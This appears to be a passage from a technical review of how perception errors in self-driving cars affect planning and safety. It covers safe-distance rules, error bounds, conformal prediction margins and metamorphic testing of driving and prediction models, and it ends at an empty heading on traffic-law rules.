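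An error model also applies only to a particular detector on a particular set of cameras. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran StreamPETR, trained on nuScenes, on a car whose five cameras were mounted differently from those in the training data. The detector had the correct calibration for the new cameras, but its mean average precision (mAP) for vehicles was only 0.041. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. Adjusting for the new cameras and their higher frame rate raised it to 0.420 without retraining. An error model fitted to the nuScenes cameras would have badly underestimated the errors on this car.

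### Errors that last

EMPERROR produces errors for one moment at a time, so it can't show what happens when a detector misses the same car for a full second. Suppose a detector that runs ten times a second misses a car in 25% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the car for a full given second is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the average detection rate is the same but each period of misses lasts one second on average, the chance is 0.25 × 0.9⁹, or about one in ten.

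Piazzoni and colleagues simulated missed detections in a car following another vehicle to a red light. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and if they were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate. Tests that treat misses as independent therefore understate the danger of losing track of a vehicle directly ahead.

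Short interruptions can still be dangerous when another road user is crossing. In a different test, Apollo received a jaywalking pedestrian's position in every frame but sometimes lost her track and treated her as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate her speed. It failed to predict that she would cross and didn't brake, much like Uber's software in Tempe. The car needs a track to predict that someone will step into its path, though it can recognize a vehicle already there as a hazard without one.

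Small errors can also build up because a car replans continually. Zhu and colleagues studied a learned planner whose plans began 0.70 m/s faster than the car was moving. Such an offset barely affects the score they had trained it on. Making the first part of a human path 1 m/s faster left its score almost unchanged. In closed loop, however, the car followed only the start of each plan before making a new one, so it repeated the excess speed every time. Its collision rate was 12.2%, compared with 4.4% for the original planner, whose plans began only 0.18 m/s too fast. A constant perception error that made every plan slightly too fast could accumulate in the same way.

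### When better detection leads to a worse decision

Correcting a perception error doesn't always improve the plan. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compared decisions based on the same detector at low and high image resolution. In one scene, the detector missed a bus at low resolution, which did no harm because the bus was outside the car's path. At high resolution it found the bus, but the position estimate wrongly placed it inside the path, so a simple braking controller braked hard unnecessarily.

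They also passed both sets of detections to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scores several candidate paths and chooses the best. In 1,440 traffic situations from the planning benchmark nuPlan, the higher resolution changed the safety of PDM-Closed's plan in only 45. It made 20 of those plans worse, which is 44% of the affected situations, the figure Cong and Luong report, but only 1.4% of all situations. The total benefit in the other 25 was about three times the total harm. On NAVSIM, another benchmark, higher resolution worsened 62% of the affected plans, and its overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

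Higher resolution helps the detector find objects it would have missed, but it also produces new false ones. In one test, the braking controller reacted to a new false object in 76% of the frames that got worse. In 62% of the frames that improved, the detector had found an object the car needed to brake for.

Any change of detector can be expected to make some decisions worse. When Cong and Luong swapped detectors that found nearly the same share of objects, 46% and 52% of the affected braking decisions got worse. With three clearly better detectors, 41 to 44% still got worse. Better detection thus reduced the share of worse decisions only slightly, although the size of each gain or loss also matters.

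These results concern single decisions, and their link to actual driving is weak. In 70 cases where the change affected PDM-Closed's safety over 8 seconds of closed-loop driving, the outcome agreed with the single-decision result 57% of the time, which is compatible with chance.

### Driving on real detections

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of errors over longer runs. Two planners drove simulated cars for 16 seconds at a time through scenes from a real drive in a city centre, making a new plan every half second. The planners were PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, a learned planner that turns random noise into a path over many small steps. A run succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, followed the traffic rules and didn't stop without reason. In the table, "adjusted" means the researchers had adapted the detector to the car's cameras.

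| Source of the objects | mAP for vehicles | PDM-Closed, successful runs | Diffusion Planner, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| StreamPETR, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| StreamPETR, adjusted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Sparse4D, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Sparse4D, adjusted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Autoware's detector, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
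| Autoware's detector, adjusted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

PDM-Closed did best with ground truth, and every adjustment to a detector helped it. Detection errors lowered its success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points. But a higher mAP did not always mean better driving. PDM-Closed succeeded more often with Autoware's adjusted detector than with the adjusted StreamPETR, which had a higher mAP. It also completed 71% of runs with a detector whose mAP was almost zero, presumably because many runs required no reaction to another vehicle.

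Diffusion Planner did better with four of the six sets of detections than with ground truth. Zhu and colleagues note that the planner itself limits its success. A planner that often reacts badly to correctly detected cars may benefit when the detector misses or misplaces some of them. The advantage was at most 4 points, so some of it may also be due to chance.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, also separated planning from perception, by replacing only the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model that still outputs detected objects, forecasts and road areas. Look tested sixteen textbook planners in its place in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Nine scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It first finds a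 drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimizes the car's motion to avoid the forecast positions of moving ones.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route, so Look concludes that UniAD's planner caused those crashes. However, more accurate detections might have prevented them. The two planners also received different detections once their paths diverged, because their simulated cameras were in different places. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car. Look could not determine whether perception or planning caused these crashes, because that would require running both planners on the true object positions.

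The textbook planner gained 19 points in scenes with an inserted stationary car and 18 with an oncoming one. It gained nothing when a car steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. It also gained 8 points in scenes with no inserted car, so part of its advantage did not come from avoiding inserted cars.

A planner could do well with ground truth but poorly with UniAD's perception. On nuPlan, which supplies true object positions and a detailed map, a simpler textbook planner scored 90.0, while the planner that won on HUGSIM scored 81.6. The simpler planner scored 34.9 on HUGSIM.

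### Telling the planner how uncertain perception is

A detector can also pass on its uncertainty by giving class probabilities, such as 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist. Uber's software in Tempe instead worked with one class at a time, and that class kept changing. The probabilities are useful to a planner only if they are calibrated, which means that about 60 of every 100 objects given those probabilities are pedestrians.

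Position estimates need calibration too. Suppose a model predicts another car's sideways position with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the planner treats the area within 2 m of that position as occupied. If the standard deviation is correct, the car will be outside this area about 5% of the time. If it is really 2 m, the car will be outside the area 32% of the time, and the planner may steer into the car. If it is really 0.5 m, the area is twice as wide as necessary, and the planner may wait behind traffic it could safely pass.

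Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, tested a planner of this kind. It computes an ellipse around each predicted position of another car, sized to contain that car's centre with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both cars and stays outside it. The researchers combined the planner with three prediction models. Trajectron++ and HAICU are nearly identical, but HAICU can also use class probabilities. The third model assumes constant velocity and a fixed amount of uncertainty. The table gives closed-loop results on nuPlan for predictions over 3 and 8 seconds. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's.

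| Prediction model | Driving score, 3 s | Driving score, 8 s | Progress, 3 s | Progress, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The driving scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. At 8 seconds, HAICU scored clearly higher than Trajectron++, but its advantage over constant velocity may be due to chance. At 3 seconds, HAICU and constant velocity scored nearly the same, while Trajectron++ made the most progress but had the lowest score.

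These results can't show that class probabilities improve driving, because nuPlan doesn't provide any. HAICU was therefore tested without the information that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. On another dataset, where HAICU was trained with class probabilities, its predictions were more accurate than those of Trajectron++, with a minADE of 5.00 m against 5.62 m at 8 seconds. On nuPlan, its predictions were less accurate, at 5.70 m against 4.71 m.

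Shah and colleagues' measurements only partly support their explanation that HAICU led to better driving because it was better calibrated. Expected calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, was 0.13 for both HAICU and Trajectron++ at 8 seconds and slightly worse for HAICU at 3 seconds. However, HAICU assigned a higher probability to what happened, and its predictions were much less spread out. The reported spread at 8 seconds implies that Trajectron++'s prediction ellipses covered roughly six times the area of HAICU's, and ellipses that large would leave a planner little room.

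The size of the ellipses doesn't fully explain the scores. When the researchers shrank Trajectron++'s ellipses to a quarter of their area, its score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. Trajectron++ sometimes missed a possible turn altogether, which smaller ellipses don't fix. Shrinking HAICU's ellipses to a third raised its score from 0.73 to 0.77, a gain of about one standard error. Testing class probabilities directly would require a perception system that supplies them for nuPlan, and the researchers suggest adding one as a next step.

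## Safe-distance and control rules with error bounds

If engineers know how wrong a car's perception can be, they can make the car leave enough room for the error. The best-known rule of this kind comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and gives the distance from which a car can always avoid hitting the one ahead. In one example at 20 m/s, that distance is 40.4 m, and modest errors in the front car's measured speed and position raise it to 43.8 m. More general methods limit how strongly an error can affect the car's actions, keep the car within a safe region around its planned trajectory, or derive a margin from past errors. All of them come with proofs that hold only while the errors match the engineers' assumptions.

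### The shortest safe gap

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns a driver's legal duty of care into formulas. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop the others from hitting it.

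The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. In the worst case RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at b_f. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_r or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front car.

The table shows this calculation for two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

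| Distance | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind, before braking | v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² | 10.25 m |
| Car behind, while braking | (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_r) | 55.1 m |
| Front car, while braking | v_f² / (2 b_f) | 25.0 m |

The car behind travels 65.4 m in total and the front car 25.0 m, so the gap must be at least the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f) = 40.4 m

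If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. When the gap falls below d_min, the car may keep accelerating at up to a for the response time, but must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, so a car that always responds this way never hits the one ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that no collisions occur.

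The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f or reverses. A higher b_f covers more vehicles but lengthens the gap. With no limit on b_f, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 65.4 m in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

The formula also compares only the cars' stopping points. That is enough when the front car brakes harder than the one behind, as the original proof assumes, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that it can miss a collision when the car behind brakes harder. Suppose the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula then gives a minimum gap of zero, although the cars get 1.9 m closer before the car behind has slowed to the front car's speed. If they start less than 1.9 m apart, the car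 behind passes through the front car in the calculation and still stops behind it. The paper adds a condition that keeps the cars apart throughout braking.

### From true distances to measured ones

These calculations use exact speeds and distances. Suppose the software may overestimate the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s and the gap by up to 1 m. A car measured at 20 m/s could then be travelling at 19 m/s and would stop in 22.6 m instead of 25.0 m, which raises the minimum gap to 42.8 m. Because the true gap may be 1 m shorter than the measured one, the measured gap must be at least 43.8 m.

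The speed error therefore adds more than twice as much to the minimum gap as the position error does. If perception takes 0.1 s longer to register that the front car is braking, ρ rises to 0.6 s and the minimum gap grows by 3.2 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not add such a margin. They expected the car to stay well above the minimum gap for comfort, so that ordinary measurement errors would rarely make an unsafe gap look safe. That expectation is doubtful in dense traffic. They note that motorway drivers at 30 m/s commonly keep much less than 45 m from the car ahead. The formula gives 79 m at that speed with the values used above, so other drivers would keep moving into the gap and the car would often be close to its minimum.

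Later work, such as *PURSS (2020)*, brought perception errors into the rule by considering the sets of actions that RSS permits. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving (2021)*, a perception error is a potential safety risk if it adds an action that RSS would forbid in the true scene. For example, measuring a 40 m gap as 41 m can let the car keep its speed when it should brake.

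Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, replace the worst case with a risk threshold. They limit the probability that the car applies a shorter safe distance than it would need with perfect information. If the errors in speed and distance are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m, a measured gap of about 43.4 m keeps the risk of being too close at 1%, and a gap of about 46.5 m keeps it at one in a million. The second figure depends heavily on the far tail of the error distribution, where engineers usually have the least data.

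Engineers can also automate the correction. The software in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) takes a formal description of a controller that assumes perfect perception, adds a stated uncertainty, and changes the controller until it is safe again.

### Lipschitz bounds and decisions that switch

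RSS deals with one kind of decision. A Lipschitz bound is more general and limits how much any output can change per unit of change in the input. For a planner π that receives the scene x̂ instead of the true scene x, it reads:

|π(x̂) − π(x)| ≤ L × |x̂ − x|

A cruise controller might add 0.2 m/s² of acceleration for every extra metre of gap. L is then 0.2, and a distance error of 1 m changes the acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s². *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) uses the same principle to limit how much delayed sensor data can change a learned driving policy's actions.

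Where a control rule switches abruptly between two actions, no finite L can bound the change in acceleration per metre of gap error. If a car accelerates at 2 m/s² when the gap is above 40.4 m and brakes at 4 m/s² when it is below, an error of a few millimetres can change the acceleration by 6 m/s². Engineers can remove this jump by spreading the change over 10 m of gap, which gives an L of 0.6 m/s² per metre. They can't do this where the car must either turn or wait.

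Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound how much worse a sensing error can make the chosen action, even if the error changes which action is chosen. Near the threshold between turning and waiting, the two may be almost equally good, so the wrong choice is only slightly worse. They call a sensing system "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the action it leads to is at most ε worse than the best action in the true scene. If the value of every action has a Lipschitz constant L, they conclude that a sensing error of at most ε/L is small enough.

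The conclusion permits twice as much error as it should, because errors can make the best action look worse and another look better at the same time. With ε = 1, an action worth 10 may appear to be worth 9, while one worth 8.1 appears to be worth 9.1. The car then chooses the second and loses 1.9. Halving the permitted error solves this.

How engineers measure the error also matters. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in its lane, the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is beside the road, the car can drive on. A 5 m error in the vehicle's position could make the car mistake one case for the other, although it is only 3.3% of the distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position in lane widths, so this error counts as more than one lane.

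Even then, the value of driving on drops steeply as an obstacle moves from just outside the car's path to just inside it. If it falls by 100 points over a fifth of a lane width, L is 500 points per lane width. To keep the loss below 5 points, the error must then stay below about 0.01 lane widths (3.5 cm), or half that after the correction. A Lipschitz bound is therefore least useful near the edge of the car's path, where a sensing error is most likely to cause a crash.

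### A tube around the planned path

In robust control, engineers assume the error limit is known and design the car's reactions to handle errors within it. They often use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again from the new position. In tube MPC, engineers also calculate how far the car can stray from the plan and require the plan to stay at least that far from any obstacle.

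Suppose the controller removes 20% of the car's deviation from its planned path at each step, while perception errors add at most 0.2 m per step. A deviation that starts within 1 m then stays within 1 m, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. A planned path that stays at least 6 m from an obstacle therefore keeps the car at least 5 m from it.

In *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025) split the car's deviation from its planned state into two parts, the difference between the true and estimated states and the difference between the estimated and planned states. They prove that both stay within fixed sets if certain matrix conditions have a solution. The proof allows perception errors with a constant bias, whereas a standard Kalman filter assumes that errors average zero. It also requires the car to follow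 a known linear model and perception errors to stay within a stated limit. Niknejad and colleagues assume that the errors stay within this limit near the conditions in the training data.

Their tests did not fully meet the second assumption. They simulated the state estimator with errors drawn from a distribution with no upper limit, and about 24% of such errors fall outside the set the design assumed. The estimates remained bounded in that run, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

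The physical test used a small wheeled robot in a 2 × 2 m area, with an overhead camera and a neural network that estimated the robot's position. The researchers based the error set on 95% of the errors in 200 test images. If errors during driving were similar and independent, one would fall outside the set about every seven seconds. The robust controller's total cost, which combines position and control effort, was 9,020, compared with 12,320 for a design that assumed Gaussian noise.

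This 27% improvement is weak evidence about cars on roads. The measured bias was at most about 0.5 cm, so the robot experiment hardly tested the ability to handle bias. The Gaussian design also depended strongly on its settings, and the comparison includes only one cost value for each controller.

### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction derives an error margin from data without assuming a particular distribution. For a camera that measures the distance to the car ahead, the method works as follows:

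1. Collect n measurements for which the true distance is known and which played no part in training.
2. Calculate the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this margin on both sides of each new measurement.

With 99 measurements and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, the probability that the true distance lies within 1.2 m of a new measurement, called the coverage, is at least 95%. The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they differ only by chance.

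If the failure rate α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of measurements, the position lies beyond the end of the list and the margin is infinite. A finite margin at a failure rate of one in a billion would therefore take about a billion measurements.

*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) combines conformal prediction with tube MPC. Several neural networks estimate the distance to the car ahead from two cameras, and the margin widens when the networks are less certain or disagree. The controller calculates the relative speed from two successive distances, assuming the car ahead keeps a constant speed between them. Since both distances must lie within their intervals, the coverage for distance and speed together is at least 1 − 2α, or 90% when α is 5%.

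The speed interval can be very wide. If each distance may be off by 0.5 m and the images are 0.1 s apart, the relative speed may be off by (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.1 = 10 m/s. In the RSS example, this would raise the required gap to almost 60 m. Images taken a second apart would reduce the speed error to 1 m/s, but the front car could brake hard in that time, which would violate the assumption.

Coverage also applies to one measurement at a time, so at ten measurements a second, a 95% interval misses the true distance once every two seconds on average. For predicted paths, one remedy is to take the largest error along each path before sorting these errors. A single margin then covers the entire path with the chosen probability.

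### When conditions change

A margin calibrated in dry weather may be too narrow in fog. If the errors are normally distributed and twice as large in fog, an interval meant for 95% coverage contains the true distance only 67% of the time. The method of Li and colleagues can widen the margin, provided the networks are less certain in fog. In a simulator, their controller kept a safe distance even in conditions unlike the training data, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover such conditions because exchangeability no longer holds. Other versions of conformal prediction recalibrate while the car is driving, but many of these guarantee coverage only on average over time, so the intervals could still fail repeatedly in one patch of fog.

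The car's own driving can also change how pedestrians behave. If engineers record pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car and use the resulting margin to let the car drive faster, pedestrians may react differently, and the recordings will no longer represent them. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a margin wide enough to be safe and then change the plan in steps. After each step, they measure the prediction errors again and add an allowance for how much the next change could affect pedestrians.

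For example, suppose a margin of 0.8 m covers the pedestrian's deviations under the current plan. If the next plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², and each 1 m/s² of change shifts the pedestrian's path by at most 0.6 m, the new margin is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 m. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each plan then keeps the chosen level of safety, with high confidence in the calibration data. They also give conditions under which the plans and margins converge. They show both results on a two-dimensional car-and-pedestrian example and on a quadcopter.

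The proof uses a Lipschitz bound on the pedestrian's behaviour, but a small change in the car's motion can switch a person's decision. Someone at the kerb may cross if the car is three seconds away and wait if it is slightly closer. A modest allowance does not cover the difference between those two paths. The method also needs more than 920 runs of the same plan before its formula gives a finite margin for 95% coverage with 99% confidence. This is practical in a simulator, but hard to arrange with real pedestrians.

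### Objects the software has missed

A limit on position errors doesn't cover a car that the software has missed, but engineers can allow for short detection failures by adding their maximum length to the response time ρ. If the software can lose the front car for up to half a second, ρ in the RSS example becomes 1.0 s and the minimum gap becomes 56.5 m.

Another approach treats missed detections as random events. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a car that follows another while its perception switches at random between working and failing. The model also includes Gaussian noise and a bounded bias. If a matrix condition holds, the average squared deviation from the desired position eventually stays below a fixed limit. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan,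 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result in continuous time for missed detections and noise. Both papers apply the method to simulated car following.

In a simplified version of the condition, the deviation shrinks to 80% of its previous value at each step with a detection and grows by 10% at each step without one. If a share p of detections is missing at random, the average squared deviation changes by a factor of 0.64(1 − p) + 1.21p per step, so it shrinks as long as p is below about 63%.

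A bound on the average squared deviation does not rule out collisions. If the average is 1 m², the deviation could still be 5 m or more up to 4% of the time. The controllers in both papers also use different settings depending on whether perception is working, so they need a way to detect when it has failed. They could plausibly do this when a tracked car disappears from one frame to the next, but not when the software never detected a pedestrian in the first place.

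For such cases, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy through three independent subsystems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar. A situation counts as safe only if at least two of them agree that it is. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability p and reports a false one with probability p. If each pair makes the same kind of mistake together with probability at most cp², the combined system errs with probability at most 6cp². With p at one in 100,000 per hour and c = 1, that is at most 0.6 errors per billion hours, within their target of one. Engineers could then test each subsystem for around 100,000 hours instead of the whole system for a billion.

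The argument depends on c, which is 1 or less only if failures don't tend to coincide. Fog, for instance, affects both cameras and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the mistakes would differ, since a camera in fog may miss a car while a lidar reports one that isn't there. This is reasonable, but 100,000 hours of testing can't confirm it. If two subsystems missed the same danger once every 10 million hours, the failure rate would be 100 times the target, yet 100,000 hours of testing would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

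### Margins that leave no room to drive

Each added margin leaves the car less room to maneuver. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. If its sideways position may be off by 0.9 m, no path is certain to stay in the lane. A controller that requires certainty then has no path to follow and needs a fallback such as braking.

Koopman and colleagues make the same objection to worst-case values in RSS. A car that must be safe on ice at all times might assume that it can brake at only 1 m/s² while the car ahead, perhaps on dry road, brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the required gap would be 206 m, and few people would want to ride in a car that stayed that far back on a dry street. The proof would still not be perfect with these values, because there is always some chance that a series of measurements is badly wrong.

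In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues propose adjusting the RSS values to the situation and the perceptual risk. Koopman and colleagues would divide driving conditions into many small domains, such as dry level roads and icy hills, each with its own limits and proof. When both cars are on ice and the front car can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s², the required gap falls from 206 m to 97 m. On a dry road, it can return to 40.4 m. The proof then holds within each domain, but it remains uncertain whether the car has identified the right domain, for example when a wet road has begun to freeze.

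## Scene changes with a known correct response: CausalAgents and metamorphic tests

Safe following distance is one of the few parts of driving that a formula can specify. In most scenes, nobody can write down the correct speed and steering in advance, and several choices may be acceptable. The tester then has no reference answer to compare with the output, which software engineers call the oracle problem. It is often easier to say how the driving should change when the scene changes. For example, the plan should stay the same if a parked car two streets away disappears, and a moving car should slow down if a pedestrian steps onto the road ahead.

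These tests have found many suspicious responses in both prediction models and complete driving models. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the tester expected the correct response, and some of the rules in use probably set the wrong expectation.

### Rules that link two scenes

Metamorphic testing is the general method. Someone checking a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but the program should give the same answer for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write it as:

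ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the original scene, x₂ the altered scene and f the driving system. The input relation (ir) defines how the scenes differ, and the output relation (or) defines how the two responses must relate.

One of their rules requires the car's steering to stay the same if other road users are added while the car is avoiding an obstacle. Another requires a change in a stated direction, with the car driving more slowly if the weather turns from sunny to rainy. The tester can apply both rules without knowing the ideal steering angle or speed.

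### Deleting the road users that don't matter

*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from Google Research and Waymo, applied a no-change rule to motion prediction. Five people watched each 20-second recording from the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as influential if even one of the five marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as influential. These were 28 m from the self-driving car on average, compared with 49 m for all road users.

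The researchers then deleted all other road users by marking their tracks as invalid at every time step. The labels describe influence on the self-driving car, so the models had to predict that car's own path. Deleting irrelevant road users should not change that path, so the recorded path remained the reference. The table gives results for three models trained only on this task, with minADE averaged over predictions of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

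| Model | minADE, original scenes | minADE after deletion | Average change per scene, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (38%) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (27%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (26%) |

Across all six model versions in the study, the change in error per scene was 25 to 38% of the original error. This figure, which the paper's abstract reports, counts improvements as well as losses, so it doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. Average accuracy fell by only 3 to 6% for the models in the table, because many predictions got better. For MultiPath++, 43% of scenes improved, and the reported figures imply that these scenes reduced the average error by 0.061 m while the scenes that got worse increased it by 0.080 m.

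An improvement is still a sign of fragility, since it suggests that irrelevant road users had been making the model's predictions worse. Most predictions moved by no more than 0.1 m, but a few moved by over 1 m, and some by up to 8 m. After one deletion, several of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

The number of deletions mattered. Averaged over the six versions, deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 m, almost as much as deleting all the influential ones (0.145 m). Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were influential ones changed it by 0.051 m, so the models did distinguish between the two groups to some extent. Much of the larger effect may have arisen because the altered scenes were so empty that they would have been rare in training. Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that the models, despite having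 a map, used parked and passing cars to work out where the road was.

### Training with fewer road users

Deleting road users during training helped modestly, as expected if empty scenes are the problem. The researchers used a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users and removed stationary ones from its training scenes with a probability of 10%. The change per scene fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m, and the error on original scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 m. Removing road users at random, whether moving or not, reduced the change less and made the model less accurate on original scenes.

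Using the human labels to choose which agents to remove helped surprisingly little. In a separate experiment, the change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 m, or from 38% to 37% of the original error. Training on the full training set instead of a tenth of it had a larger effect and roughly halved the change per scene, from 0.448 to 0.226 m.

### Later retests

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels to test two somewhat newer models, MTR and EDA. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed minADE by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, again counting changes in either direction. Deleting the influential ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%, four to five times as much. In the 2022 tests, the two deletions had nearly the same effect, so the newer models seem better at distinguishing the two groups, though differences in training make the comparison rough.

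Jost and colleagues found less encouraging results when they estimated how much each road user helped or harmed a prediction. For the model MTR, influential road users were only slightly more likely to help than chance would suggest. They also trained another model, QEANet, five times on the same data with different random seeds. The road users that helped predictions differed between the five versions almost as much as if they had been picked at random.

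They also added a filter that limits how much information about other road users reaches the prediction. The filter lowered the effect of irrelevant deletions to 11.6% for MTR and 14.8% for EDA. It also lowered the effect of influential deletions, which they count as a gain in robustness. That's debatable, because a model should respond when a road user that matters disappears, and a weaker response could mean that it gives too little weight to other road users.

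In a second retest, *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on ordinary scenes and tested them on the 15% of scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, after deleting those road users. minADE rose by 23 to 35%. Unlike the similar figures from 2022, this rise measures a loss of accuracy. However, the test scenes differed from the training scenes even before the deletion. A simple model that used only the self-driving car's own track, and so couldn't be affected by deleting anyone, also got 6% worse. Part of the rise therefore probably comes from harder scenes. Running the models on the same crowded scenes without deletions would show how much.

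All of these are open-loop tests of prediction. Metamorphic tests in a simulator can show whether the car drives differently.

### CoCoMagic: did an update make the driving worse?

CoCoMagic, a method by Yousefizadeh and colleagues, compares two versions of one driving system. They used the simulator CARLA to compare the original InterFuser, an end-to-end model that uses cameras and lidar, with a version retrained on additional simulated data. Five of their eleven rules require the car to slow down, for example when a pedestrian appears ahead or night falls. The other six require its steering to remain unchanged during an avoidance manoeuvre.

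For each pair of scenes, the program measures how far a version's response falls short of the rule. Call this E, with negative values meaning that the version met the rule. The search looks for pairs with a large value of:

difference = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

In one pair, the original scene was an empty junction in clear weather, and the altered scene had rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The old version stopped at a safe distance. The retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, with a violation of 1.14, so the difference between the versions was also 1.14. If both versions had passed the pedestrian in the same way, the difference would have been zero, so the search does not favor faults that both versions share.

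Among 2,623 pairs, 412 initially showed a difference above the threshold of 0.2. The simulator doesn't behave identically every time, so the researchers ran those pairs twice more and took the median. That left 359 pairs above the threshold, 296 involving the speed rules and 63 the steering rules. The formula ignores which version did better, so some of these differences are improvements rather than new faults. The search was also designed to find differences, so it can't show how often they occur in normal driving.

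The repeated runs removed 13% of the alarms as products of chance, but repetition can't remove an alarm caused by a mistaken rule. Yousefizadeh and colleagues relied on three earlier studies for the rules. They checked that each original scene met the rule's conditions, such as containing an obstacle to avoid, and left out rules that CARLA couldn't carry out. Four industry experts rated the explanations of the differences, but not the driving rules.

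### AutoMT: rules from traffic law

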